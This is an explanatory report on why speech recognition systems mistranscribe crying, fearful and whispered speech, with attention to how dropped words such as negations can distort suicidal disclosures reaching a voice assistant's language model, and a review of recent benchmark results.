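# Speech recognition errors on crying, whispered, slurred and disfluent speech from people in distress

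## How does a voice assistant turn speech into text for its language model?

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into written words. Dictation apps, phone assistants and automated call lines all use it. In many of these, ASR writes a transcript, a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) generates a reply, and a synthesiser speaks the reply. An assistant with this design is called a cascaded voice assistant. Its language model never receives the sound, so when a speaker makes a disclosure (a statement that reveals suicidal thoughts, intent or plans), the model can respond only to the words that ASR wrote down.

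On clear, calm speech those words are nearly always right. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine open ASR models on audiobook recordings and counted between 1.5 and 3.5 errors per hundred words. People in crisis often speak differently. Crying breaks up speech because sobs interrupt the breath and tighten the throat. People whisper without vibrating their vocal folds, and may do so to keep a parent or partner in the next room from hearing. Slurred speech has blurred consonants and vowels. Alcohol, sedating medicines or exhaustion can cause it in somebody who normally speaks clearly, while dysarthria is slurring caused by weak or poorly coordinated speech muscles. Disfluent speech is full of fillers, repetitions, false starts, blocks and long pauses, which become more frequent when a speaker is frightened or ashamed, or is trying to say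 something for the first time.

### From the microphone to the encoder

In an invented example, someone says quietly to a phone late at night, "Um I I don't want to be here any more", pausing for most of a second before "any more".

The microphone converts air pressure into a stream of numbers, which the app sends onward in small chunks. A quiet voice may barely rise above the room noise, and the network can lose chunks on the way, as *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) points out. Background talk does more damage. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed audio to eleven current ASR systems, including audiobook sentences replayed in a room with a distant microphone and several people talking. On those sentences, the systems made between 39 and 95 errors per hundred words, mostly by leaving words out. A later step can sometimes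 guess what was said in a short gap from the surrounding words, but it can't recover the lost sound.

The audio next goes to the voice activity detector (VAD), a small model that decides which stretches contain speech. Its sensitivity is typically adjustable. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes a threshold from 0 to 1, with higher values requiring louder audio. Some apps use the VAD only to split the recording into segments, while others discard whatever it classes as silence. In one of the set-ups that Mansoor and colleagues tested, discarding this audio raised errors on whispered English from about 10 to 51 per hundred words. Later steps cannot repair the loss because they receive neither the discarded audio nor any sign that it is missing. Developers can protect soft beginnings, such as the "um I" in the example, by keeping a little audio from before the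 VAD detects speech. OpenAI's sample settings keep 300 milliseconds.

Endpointing is deciding that a speaker has finished so the assistant can answer. The simplest method is a timer on silence, and OpenAI's sample settings end the turn after 500 milliseconds. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) analysed Turkish speech and found that the median pause inside a turn lasted 0.50 seconds, so a half-second timer would interrupt at about half of these pauses. To interrupt at no more than one in ten, the assistant would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn, which would make conversation sluggish. *Streaming Endpointer for Spoken Dialogue using Neural Audio Codecs and Label-Delayed Training* (2025) describes a trained detector whose premature cut-offs fell mostly at short silences in mid-utterance. A modified training method reduced those but moved some of the cut-offs to longer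 silences.

A system can instead judge from the words whether the sentence is complete. OpenAI offers a mode that does this and waits longer after a trailing "uhhm". It might not help in the invented example, because "I don't want to be here" is already a complete sentence. If the turn ends there, the language model receives text that could be a remark about a party, with nothing to show that "any more" is missing.

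This loss can at least be repaired in principle, since the missing words may arrive as a second message. Mishra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *MTVA-Bench*, a test of language models for telephone agents from the voice company Smallest AI, that a VAD sometimes cuts one sentence into two or three messages, and they check whether the model reads the pieces together. But the speaker has to keep talking after the assistant has started to reply, and someone who was struggling to get the words out may stop. Anthropic's help page for speaking with Claude, *Use voice mode*, advises users who get interrupted to pause less between thoughts or to hold down a button while they talk. Someone who is sobbing may be able to hold down the button but not to shorten their pauses.

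The remaining audio goes to the acoustic encoder, the part of the ASR model that converts sound into lists of numbers describing its frequencies from moment to moment. Fine distinctions can be lost at this stage. For instance, vocal-fold vibration helps to distinguish "d" from "t", and a whisper has none. Some encoders also compress the signal heavily. Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of each recording and compared two models of similar size. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which compresses lightly, made 33.9 errors per hundred words, while Granite-Speech-2B, which compresses heavily, made 43.4. The models also had different training data, so compression may not explain the whole gap. The next component can often use context to restore what the encoder blurs, but this can also introduce new errors.

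### Why the decoder writes likely words

The decoder is the part of an ASR model that writes the transcript. In most current systems it works one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and bases each choice on the encoder's output and on the words already written. Bayes' rule shows how the two sources of evidence combine:

P(word | sound, earlier words) ∝ P(sound | word, earlier words) × P(word | earlier words)

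The first factor in the product measures how well the sound fits a candidate word. The second measures how common that word is after the earlier ones, regardless of the sound. A decoder doesn't have to multiply them explicitly, but training leads to something close to it.

For example, suppose that "I want" is five times as common as "I don't" in the training text. If a speaker clearly says "I don't want to be here any more", the sound after "I" might fit "don't" a hundred times better than "want". The odds are then 100 × 1/5, or 20 to 1, in favour of "don't". If the speaker mumbles the word through tears, the sound might fit "don't" only twice as well. The odds then fall to 2 × 1/5, or 0.4 to 1, and the decoder writes "I want to be here any more". A decoder that compares whole sentences, rather than committing to each word in turn, could still correct the error because "any more" normally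 follows a negative. It could not do so if endpointing had already cut off "any more".

The preference for common words comes from training. A decoder learns from recordings paired with transcripts, and according to *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), it also acquires an internal language model, which captures which words tend to follow which. Engineers can isolate this model by setting the acoustic input to zero. In one common design, a network J scores the sum of an acoustic vector f and a language vector g. If J(f + g) ≈ J(f) + J(g), removing f leaves approximately the scores the decoder would give based on the preceding words alone. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023), a survey, adds that this bias becomes a problem when the speech in use differs greatly from the speech in training. Recordings with transcripts are mostly of people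 reading aloud, presenting or conversing in a fairly neutral voice. Crying or slurred speech therefore gives the decoder weak and unfamiliar acoustic evidence, while its bias toward common wording remains just as strong.

These expectations prevent many errors. With 30% of the audio blanked out, the one model without a language component in the study by Ginjala and colleagues made 58.9 errors per hundred words, far more than Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, and many of its extra words were phonetic garble. A decoder with strong expectations can make errors that are harder to recognise because they are fluent English. When a speaker with an Indian accent read out "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", Whisper, OpenAI's ASR model, produced "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A decoder can even write words where nobody spoke. Ginjala and colleagues tested read speech with varied accents and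 artificial damage, so their figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its size in distressed speakers. The bias can also help a decoder transcribe a disclosure correctly, because some phrases that people use to speak of suicide are stock phrases, which it may complete from a few clear syllables.

### What reaches the language model

Before the transcript leaves the ASR system, a clean-up step adds punctuation and may write numbers as digits. Some products can also remove disfluencies. Mansoor and colleagues describe Google's Gemini and the speech company ElevenLabs as producing verbatim text, disfluencies included, by default and offering clean text as a setting. The clean version of the example would be "I don't want to be here any more", which keeps the meaning but loses the hesitation. Self-corrections are riskier to remove. If a speaker said (another invented case) "I can't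 go on, no, I mean I'm fine", a clean transcript might keep only "I'm fine". The app could still give the language model the rest if it had stored the verbatim text or the audio.

Even a perfect verbatim transcript leaves out how the words were spoken. In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) give the example of "I'm fine", which can express reassurance, irritation, resignation or distress depending on timing, loudness and voice quality. The language model at the end of a cascade receives only the words. It is usually text-aligned, meaning that its developers did its safety training on written messages.

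A capable language model can sometimes use clues in the text to reconstruct what the earlier steps lost. "I want to be here any more" is odd English, so a model might infer the missing "don't", but nothing in "I want to be here" suggests that a word is missing. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found that stronger and weaker language models lost a similar share of their performance when they answered questions from ASR text. They conclude that the damage largely reflects the information lost in recognition. Korean question answering is far from a crisis conversation, but the reasoning carries over because even a better model cannot use a clue that is missing from the transcript.

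### Word error rate

The standard measure of ASR accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the transcript with a correct text, using as few edits as possible, and counts three kinds of error. A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra word. Then

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words actually spoken

Because extra words count, WER can exceed 100%.

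Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure how much an error changes the meaning, so a harmless transcript can score worse than a misleading one. In an invented example, a speaker says "I don't want to be here any more" and ASR drops "don't". This reverses the meaning, but it is only 1 error in 8 words, a WER of 12.5%. If the speaker had said "Um I I don't want to be here any more" and ASR had dropped "um" and one "I", the WER would be 20% (2 errors in 10 words), even though the meaning would be intact.

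WER also depends on which text is treated as correct. Against a clean reference of 8 words, the transcript that lost "um" and "I" scores 0%, while a verbatim transcript scores 25% because it has two extra words. Averaging over many recordings hides still more detail. Mansoor and colleagues observe that a WER of 9% on a message of eleven similar sentences could mean one wrong word in every eleven or one missing sentence.

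In *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025), two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with their ASR transcripts and rated whether each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The utterances came from telephone calls after cataract surgery and from mock general-practice consultations. Word error rate (WER) and the other standard measures tested, including ones designed to compare meaning, corresponded poorly to the clinicians' ratings. Before discussing their differences, the clinicians agreed only moderately, on 79% of items. Most of their disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or minimal impact.

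In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) added noise to 272 consultations in which actors played the patients, then had a language model write clinical notes from the transcripts. Steady background noise raised the word error rate (WER) by 0.71 percentage points and nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes. One transcript dropped the "don't" from "I don't see that larger circular rash", the same error as in the invented disclosure. Neither study recorded people in a suicidal crisis, but a dropped negation counts as only one word error in any conversation.

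### Cascaded and audio-native assistants in 2026

An audio-native model processes sound directly, without depending on a transcript. The best-known consumer products have moved in this direction. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade of three models, its successor processed audio within a single model, and since July 2026 the product has run on GPT-Live, which can listen and speak at the same time. Riley (October 2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* that Grok Voice 3.0 competes with OpenAI's and Google's models on an index of speech-to-speech systems.

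Claude appears to be an exception among the leading assistants. Anthropic does not explicitly describe the design, but on the web and desktop the user's spoken words appear as text in the chat box, and the same models answer typed chat. According to Mishra and colleagues, cascades also remain the usual design for automated telephone agents.

Audio-native products still have some of the weaknesses of a cascade. VAD is on by default in OpenAI's speech-to-speech sessions for developers, so a pause can still end a turn too early. GPT-Live hands harder questions to a separate model, and OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide says developers can connect an existing text workflow for this. If that workflow receives only the words, the tone of voice is lost. Some models that accept audio also behave much like cascades internally, as *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found for Ultravox. The same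 OpenAI guide still recommends a chained pipeline for developers who want to store the transcript and run policy checks before any reply, as a health service or helpline might well want to do.

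## Does crying or fear make speech harder to transcribe?

Crying or fear usually makes speech harder to transcribe, but estimates range from a few extra errors per hundred words to about sixteen. The estimates vary with how upset people sounded, what they were saying, where the microphone was and which speech recognition model the researchers tested.

### What crying and fear do to the voice

*Are you laughing, smiling or crying?* (Erickson, Menezes and Sakakibara, 2009) gives one of the closest descriptions of real crying speech, based on a single speaker. It analyses an informal telephone conversation in which Erickson, who was grieving for her mother, sometimes laughed and sometimes cried as she talked. In words with an "o" vowel, her pitch averaged 243 hertz (vibrations of the vocal folds per second) when sad and 190 when neutral, but each average comes from only three words. The researchers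 left out a fourth sad word, "going", because she sobbed it so briefly that it had no perceptible vowel.

Raising the pitch of a voice can make vowels harder to identify, even though pitch doesn't distinguish one English word from another. Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify, and the vocal folds produce sound only at multiples of the pitch. A formant near 380 hertz stands out clearly at a pitch of 190 hertz, which has a multiple at 380, but less clearly at a pitch of 243 hertz, where the nearest multiples are 243 and 486.

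Crying may also lower the formants. In *Some non-F0 cues to emotional speech*, Erickson, Shochi and colleagues found that three of the formants were 5 to 10% lower in a tearful "leave" than in a calm "leave" from the same speaker. They suggest that the larynx drops during sobbing, which lengthens the throat. ASR models handle larger differences in pitch and formants between men's and women's voices, so these changes alone probably cause few errors.

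Sobs disrupt transcription more directly because they interrupt words. A gasp in the middle of "anyone" splits it into two fragments, and the decoder may write both as short words or drop one. Gasps can also be voiced. *Using CCA-Fused Cepstral Features in a Deep Learning-Based Cry Diagnostic System* describes in-breaths in newborns' crying that are strong enough to vibrate the vocal folds. If adults' sobs do the same, the encoder receives vowel-like sounds that aren't part of any word, and the decoder may transcribe them as words.

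Tears also block the nose. English speakers make "m" and "n" by sending air through the nose, so when it is blocked, they sound more like "b" and "d". The "n" in "don't" is already short in quick speech, so congestion can weaken one of the few cues that a sentence is negative.

Fear affects the voice through breathing and muscle tension. According to *Deconstructing demographic bias in speech-based machine learning models for digital health*, strong anxiety raises the air pressure below the vocal folds and can cause tremor, irregular vibration and breaks in pitch. A break may briefly remove the vibration that helps the encoder distinguish "d" from "t". A tremor makes the voice waver several times a second, close to the rate of ordinary syllables, so one long vowel may resemble two.

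Frightened people don't all sound alike. *Voice Stress Analysis* describes an emergency in which the pilot's pitch jumped mainly at the first incident, while the co-pilot's jumped only at the last one before the crash. For anxiety, the systematic review *Measuring negative emotions and stress through acoustic correlates in speech* found mixed results for pitch, and one of the studies it covers linked anxiety to quieter speech and longer pauses. *Association between acoustic speech features and non-severe levels of anxiety and depression* reports that anxious people tend to speak faster but pause more, and that results for loudness differ between studies.

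An anxious speaker may produce quick bursts of words separated by silences. Speaking fast shortens consonants and runs them together, and the silences can cause the system to stop recording before the speaker has finished. Someone who is panicking may shout instead, which raises the pitch further and can overload the microphone.

Researchers need recordings with reliable transcripts to count the errors this causes, but no public collection of transcribed real crying speech appears to exist. Few people would agree to release such recordings, and a transcriber could identify some sobbed words, such as Erickson's "going", only from the rest of the sentence. The evidence on crying is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from actors.

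A convincing performance of grief could leave out some of the changes to vowels and consonants that make real crying hard to transcribe. *Exploratory Study of Some Acoustic and Articulatory Characteristics of Sad Speech* compared the sad speech of two women, one American and one Japanese, in spontaneous conversation with their later imitations of it. The imitations had similar pitch and voice quality, but the speakers moved their mouths differently.

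### Actors sobbing and shouting nonsense

For *BERSting at the Screams* (2025), Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues had 98 professional actors record themselves at home on their phones. An app gave each actor a phrase, one of seven emotions and a place to put the phone, such as beside the face, inside a bag or behind a wall. The actor then spoke, shouted and screamed the phrase. All 14 phrases were nonsense, such as "zebra cats walking on lamps" and "five dollar slaw onion cure". The dataset, BERSt, has 4,526 clips totalling a little under four hours.

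The researchers ran five ASR models on the recordings. The table gives the WER for neutral speech and for the three emotions that at least one model transcribed least accurately.

| Model | Neutral | Sadness | Fear | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper medium.en | 23.2% | 39.4% | 35.7% | 35.6% |
| Whisper turbo | 22.3% | 39.1% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| FastConformer | 34.4% | 39.1% | 45.4% | 46.7% |
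| QuartzNet | 58.2% | 61.2% | 71.9% | 72.7% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 70.3% | 74.2% | 82.6% | 81.8% |

The actors used the same phrases for every emotion, so wording can't explain these differences. The people who cleaned the recordings noticed that actors played sadness as sobbing. Sobbing is a high-arousal form of sadness. Arousal is how activated an emotion is, so panic is high-arousal and quiet despair is low-arousal.

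Both versions of Whisper made the most errors on sadness, while the other three models did worse on fear and surprise than on sadness. Tuttösí and colleagues don't explain why. Whisper sometimes writes text where nobody is speaking, and it may have done so during the sobs. The paper doesn't count inserted words separately from other errors, so its results can't confirm this.

Loudness and distance mattered about as much as emotion. With Whisper medium.en, WER rose from 24.2% on speech that wasn't shouted to 39.8% on shouting, and from 24.9% with the phone near the body to 45.1% with it outside the room. The figures for each emotion pool all these conditions, so the 39.4% for sadness includes shouting and speech recorded from outside the room. The paper gives no separate figure for someone sobbing into a phone at their ear.

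Even on neutral, unshouted speech recorded near the body, Whisper medium.en had a word error rate of 17.3% on BERSt. Some of the phones were in pockets or bags, but the nonsense phrases probably contributed too. Nothing in "zebra cats walking on" makes "lamps" likely, so the decoder gives the correct word a low probability. Most disclosures are far more predictable, so context would prevent some of these errors. BERSt is therefore better evidence that an emotional voice causes errors than of how many it would cause in a disclosure.

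### Emotional speech from online videos

Results on more natural speech look much better. In July 2026, Ayllon and colleagues at the voice-AI company Hume AI published a benchmark that includes 620 emotional clips from public online videos. The clips total about 50 minutes and cover 15 emotions. They ran 40 ASR systems on the clips and reported results mainly for the ten best.

Those ten systems had WERs of 7.7 to 11.8% on low-arousal negative speech, which included sadness, grief, pain, boredom and anxiety. All ten transcribed high-arousal negative speech, such as anger and fear, more accurately than joyful or excited speech. ElevenLabs' Scribe, the most accurate system overall, had a WER of 4.2% on the angry and frightened clips and 7.8% on the joyful ones. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the strongest open model, had WERs of 4.4% and 9.3%, respectively.

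Ayllon and colleagues suggest that training recordings contain too little joyful speech, and that laughter and joy distort pronunciation more than anger and fear do. Laughter may distort pronunciation by breaking up vowels. In the telephone conversation that Erickson and colleagues studied, a vowel could break into three separate bursts of sound when the speaker laughed through a word. They did not see this in her sad or neutral words.

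The word error rates (WER) for sad speech are low compared with those on BERSt, but they still matter for a short disclosure. If each word had the same independent chance of an error, the probability of transcribing eight words perfectly would be (1 − WER)⁸, which is 53% at a WER of 7.7% and 37% at 11.8%. In practice, errors cluster in the most difficult clips, so more sentences than this would be transcribed perfectly. Many of the remaining errors would be harmless.

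It is harder to say how much of the WER is due to emotion, because the paper reports no result for neutral speech in the same set of clips. The nearest comparison is Hume's separate test of accents, in which the top ten systems had WERs of 4.4 to 7.0% on native English speakers. This suggests that sadness adds a few errors per hundred words, although the clips differ in other ways. The top ten systems had WERs of 12.5 to 19.5% on speech with background noise, so noise may cause them more errors than sadness does.

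The test may also be too easy. At least three people reviewed each clip, but they were correcting a machine transcript. When a sob obscured a word, they may have accepted the machine's guess, which would hide any error. People who are crying too hard to be understood are also less likely to post the video. Hume's own model assigned the initial emotion labels, so the sample may favour emotions that are easy for software to detect. If the clips were spread evenly, each emotion had only about 41 clips, or about three minutes of speech. Hume also sells voice AI and has a commercial interest in showing that emotion matters, which would instead tend to make its results overstate the effect of emotion.

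### Why the two studies differ

Much of the gap between 39% and roughly 10% has little to do with emotion. Hume used ordinary speech, while BERSt used nonsense and put some of the recording phones behind walls. The systems also differed, since Whisper medium.en dates from 2022 and Hume's range covers only the best ten of 40 systems tested in 2026.

The two studies also recorded different kinds of sadness. Erickson and colleagues distinguish passive sadness, in which the voice is usually low, soft and breathy, from active grieving, in which it is high and has extra energy at high frequencies. BERSt's actors, who had to shout and scream many of their lines, mostly seem to have produced active grieving. Hume's grouping combines grief with boredom. Someone sobbing to a voice assistant would sound more like the actors but speak in ordinary sentences like the people in the videos. A current system's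 WER for such a person probably lies between the two results, but neither study shows where.

The results for fear seem to conflict more sharply. Fear was among the hardest emotions for all five models on BERSt, but it is in the easiest group in Hume's results. Hume's published figures combine fear with anger, which may explain much of the difference. On BERSt, Whisper medium.en had a WER of 29.3% on anger and 35.7% on fear, so a group with many angry clips could have a low error rate even if the frightened clips were hard to transcribe. Hume's results are therefore weak evidence that current systems transcribe panic well.

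### Is it the voice or the words?

Frightened or grieving people also choose different words and may say less. An ASR model could make errors because of the wording even if the voice were clear. Older studies show how easily the effects of wording and voice can be confused.

In *Emotion Impacts Speech Recognition Performance*, Munot and Nenkova (2019) tested systems from IBM, Amazon and Google on several collections of acted speech. In one collection, 91 actors spoke the same 12 sentences in six emotions. Neutral speech was the easiest to transcribe, and sad and fearful speech were the hardest. But the choice of sentence mattered far more than the emotion. The F-value, which compares the variation due to a factor with the variation left unexplained, was 2,163 for sentence and 57 for emotion.

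When actors improvised whole conversations, the order changed and sad speech did best. The researchers had no reference transcripts of these conversations, so they measured how much the three systems' transcripts differed. The difference was 18.8% for sad conversations, 20.7% for neutral ones and more than 23% for angry and happy ones. Only parts of each conversation were emotional, and the emotion was milder than in the fixed sentences. As in the newer studies, sad speech was hard to transcribe when actors performed it intensely in fixed phrases, and much less so in freer speech.

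*ASR and Emotional Speech* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that comparisons of free speech can mislead. The study ran four speech recognition systems on acted laboratory dialogues, YouTube monologues and scenes from the television series *Friends*. In the laboratory dialogues, the word error rate was higher for neutral speech (36.3%) than for sad speech (29.5%) or angry speech (22.8%).

Length probably explains this. About 60% of the neutral utterances had ten words or fewer, compared with 45% of the angry ones, and short utterances give the decoder little context. On the same dialogues, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on those of thirty or more. If upset speakers also used longer sentences, an emotional voice could therefore cause errors without raising the average error rate. A brief disclosure can have both problems, an unusual voice and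 little context. Current systems make far fewer errors overall than most of those tested in 2023, but they still depend on context.

Li and colleagues also grouped words by how pleasant people had rated them. Averaged over the four systems, 36.1% of the most unpleasant words in the laboratory dialogues were transcribed incorrectly, compared with 26.3% of the most pleasant. The other two collections showed gaps in the same direction. This could matter for disclosures that name death or pain directly. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a word's unpleasantness from that of how common it is or how the speaker said it. It also has little bearing on indirect disclosures such as "I don't want to be here any more" (an invented example), which contains no especially unpleasant word.

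### Synthetic emotion as a test and as training data

Speech synthesis lets researchers keep the words the same across emotions without relying on a few phrases or on nonsense. In *ASR for Affective Speech*, Wu and Lee (2026) used three synthesisers to produce angry, happy, neutral, sad and surprised versions of thousands of audiobook sentences. They transcribed the results with Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. On the test sentences, its WER was 1.7% for the original human readings, 3.6% for speech from CosyVoice2, 7.4% for MaskGCT and 9.2% for EmoVoice.

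Most of the errors were substitutions. Wu and Lee conclude that emotion mainly changes how words sound.

Emotion may not explain the whole rise. The comparison is between human readers and synthetic voices, and the synthetic figures include the neutral voice. The paper gives no separate WER for each emotion, so some of the errors may come from the synthesis itself. The synthetic speech scored 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5 on an automatic quality measure, about the same as the human readings at 4.1, so poor sound quality is an unlikely cause. But a synthesiser can skip or repeat words in a clear voice. Speech from MaskGCT and EmoVoice led to more deletions and insertions than speech from CosyVoice2, which Wu and Lee take as a sign of such mistakes. In those cases Qwen2-Audio may have correctly transcribed the words the synthesiser produced.

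The same recordings can serve as training data. Wu and Lee selected clips that caused more substitutions than the human reading of the same sentence, but no more deletions or insertions. This removed many clips in which the synthesiser had probably misread the text. To keep only clearly emotional clips, they also required a separate model to score each one more than one standard deviation from the average on arousal, pleasantness or dominance. They then fine-tuned a small part of Qwen2-Audio's encoder on the selected clips.

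The best versions made modestly fewer errors on real recordings outside their training data. Word error rate (WER) fell from 15.8 to 15.6% on one set of podcast speech and from 15.4 to 14.4% on another. On the acted laboratory dialogues that Li and colleagues had used, it fell from 9.3 to 8.7%. The gains were largest for strongly emotional speech. Accuracy on ordinary audiobooks barely changed, with WERs of 1.7 to 2.1% after training with the selected clips.

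Training on all of EmoVoice's output, including the faulty clips, raised WER on the laboratory dialogues from 9.3 to 13.8%. Even the best selection of clips included little speech resembling panic or sobbing, because Wu and Lee didn't synthesise fear and two of the three synthesisers produced mostly low-arousal speech.

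## Why do some systems lose whispered words?

Systems that do badly on whispers mostly leave words out rather than transcribe them incorrectly. Where researchers could trace the loss, the main cause was a speech detector that classified whispering as background noise. Several current systems transcribe whispers almost as accurately as normal speech, so the loss is avoidable.

People whisper into a phone when someone nearby mustn't hear them. *Asking for help without asking for help* draws on 192 recorded calls to a UK police service. Domestic violence callers may not be able to ask for help directly because the perpetrator may be listening. A related analysis of 200 calls, *how to get emergency help from the police without asking for it*, also discusses "silent" calls from people in immediate danger who can't speak. These callers were afraid of another person, but someone hiding a disclosure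 from family may also keep it short and indirect, which leaves few other clues if the system misses a word.

### What a whisper lacks

A whisper has no pitch because the vocal folds don't vibrate. Its sound comes from air rushing through a narrowed throat. The tongue and lips still shape this hiss into formants, so people can usually understand it, but the formants are harder to pick out than in normal speech. *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (Farhadipour, Beigi and colleagues, 2025) describes whispers as weaker than normal speech, with energy spread more evenly across frequencies and the first two formants shifted upward. The weak, evenly spread energy makes a whisper resemble the noise of a fan or the wind.

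Lin, Patel and Scharenborg (2023), in *Improving Whispered Speech Recognition Performance using Pseudo-whispered based Data Augmentation*, tested which of these changes causes the most errors. They used wTIMIT, a set of recordings of 48 speakers from the United States and Singapore reading sentences both normally and in a whisper. They made two altered versions of the normal recordings, one that removed the contribution of the vocal folds and one that kept the voice but shifted and blurred the formants.

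A recognition system trained only on normal speech had a word error rate of 51.2% on the unaltered recordings. Changing the formants alone raised the rate to 56.5%, and removing the vocal folds' contribution alone raised it to 78.0%. Making both changes raised it only slightly further, to 79.7%. The rate for real whispers was 101.9%, so they must differ from normal speech in other ways too, perhaps in loudness or in how people move their mouths.

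These small systems were trained on about 29 hours of speech and got half the words wrong even in a normal voice, so the order of the causes is more informative than the size of the effects. When Lin and colleagues added real whispers to the training data, WER on whispers fell to 63.5%, compared with 56.3% on normal speech. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the systems' unfamiliarity with whispers rather than from a loss of information in the sound.

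### Eleven current systems on the same whispers

The most extensive recent test of whispers is part of a comparison of eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues ran in October and early November 2026. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Zoom hosted nine of them, and the researchers deployed the other two, Whisper Large V3 and Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, themselves. One team member whispered 16 scripted messages of the kind people might send to a friend, a colleague or an AI assistant.

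To see whether the results held for other voices, Mansoor and colleagues used *EARS* (Richter, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection recorded for research on cleaning up noisy speech. Its 107 speakers, aged 18 to 75, each read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Mansoor and colleagues took four parts of the passage from every speaker, which gave 428 normal and 428 whispered clips. Because the speakers and words were the same in both sets, any difference in WER should come from the whispering. The table gives the results on EARS.

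| System | WER, normal | WER, whispered | Whispered words left out | Speakers with a whispered WER of 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0 |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
| OpenAI GPT-Realtime-Whisper | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0 |
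| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% | 7.3% | 17 |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.5 Pro | 1.2% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 16 |
| Whisper Large V3, self-hosted | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% | 20 |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 45 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, self-hosted | 1.1% | 32.0% | 30.6% | 56 |

Whispering raised the WER of the first five systems by less than one percentage point, but it raised Zoom's by 24 points and the Qwen deployment's by 31. Accuracy on normal speech did not predict this, since Zoom and Gemini had the same WER when people spoke normally. In the team's own recordings, Zoom and GPT-Live-Transcribe also had similar WERs on messages read aloud in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%), but on the whispered messages their WERs were 34.7% and 8.8%.

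Nearly all the extra errors on EARS were deletions. Zoom left out 23.3% of the whispered words but replaced only 1.3% with other words. A decoder guessing from weak sound would probably write many wrong words, as it might with mumbled or tearful speech. The omissions suggest that the decoder often received no sound or treated what it received as silence.

The losses were also concentrated in a few messages. Four systems (Qwen, Zoom and the two from AssemblyAI) had WERs of 30.5 to 46.6% on the team's whispered recordings. Each had a WER of 50% or more on 5 or 6 of the 16 messages and lost 2 to 4 messages almost entirely.

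AssemblyAI's newer model, for example, had a WER of 30.5%. Five of the 16 messages had a WER of at least 50%, and three of those had at least 90%. If all the messages were equally long, the other eleven averaged at most about 11%. Such a system would usually transcribe a whispered message with modest errors, but it would make severe errors in about one message in three. On EARS, too, more than half of the speakers had a WER below 20% with Zoom, so a developer who tested it on a few colleagues' whispers could easily miss the problem.

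A cut-off ending is harder for the assistant to detect than a completely missing message, which leaves it nothing to answer. Mansoor and colleagues count an ending as cut off when at least the last three words are missing, and both AssemblyAI models cut off the endings of 4 of the 16 whispered messages. In an invented example, someone whispers "I'm going to bed and not waking up". If the last four words go missing, the language model receives "I'm going to bed", a complete and ordinary sentence.

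WER doesn't show this difference. Zoom had a slightly higher whispered WER than AssemblyAI's newer model but cut off none of the endings. The paper doesn't explain why some systems cut off endings. Whispering uses more air than normal speech, so speakers may run short of breath and say their last words most faintly.

Settings meant to speed up transcription can also reduce accuracy. OpenAI lets developers choose how long GPT-Live-Transcribe waits before it commits to words. Switching from the "low" delay to the "minimal" one raised WER from 7.4 to 9.3% on the quiet messages and from 8.8 to 13.6% on the whispered ones. The final text arrived no sooner, although this test didn't measure how quickly provisional text appeared.

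These figures could differ for a real whispered disclosure. The EARS recordings are unusually clean because Richter and colleagues made them in a chamber that absorbs echoes, using a low-noise, high-sensitivity microphone about a metre away, and an operator had speakers repeat faulty segments. A frightened person might whisper more faintly, into a phone under a blanket, with a television on. They might also hold the phone much closer, which would help.

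The EARS text is the Rainbow Passage, which speech researchers have used for decades and which may be in some systems' training data. A decoder trained on a passage can fill in words that are barely audible, so the best results may overstate how well those systems recognize whispers. Familiar text is less likely to explain the poor results. The team's own messages were new, but there were only 16 recordings, all from one reader, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the share of words that Qwen left out is 15 to 58%. The speakers in both sets were reading text, not whispering out of fear.

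The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software, is developing its own speech recognition model and does business with some of the providers it tested. They published their code, their own recordings and every transcript, so others can check the scoring. The hosted systems are transcription services for developers, and consumer assistants from the same companies may process audio differently.

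### Where the words disappear

Premature endpointing, in which a service may mistake a faint whisper for the silence at the end of a turn, can explain only a minority of the missing words. Mansoor and colleagues tested this on the 16 whispered messages. Turning off AssemblyAI's end-of-turn detection reduced the words left out by its newer model only from 25.7 to 22.7%, and the older model still left out 25.7%. Making Zoom wait for five seconds of silence, instead of 0.6, reduced the words it left out from 27.6 to 21.2%. The rest may have been lost in the recognition model or in a speech detector that outsiders can't see or adjust.

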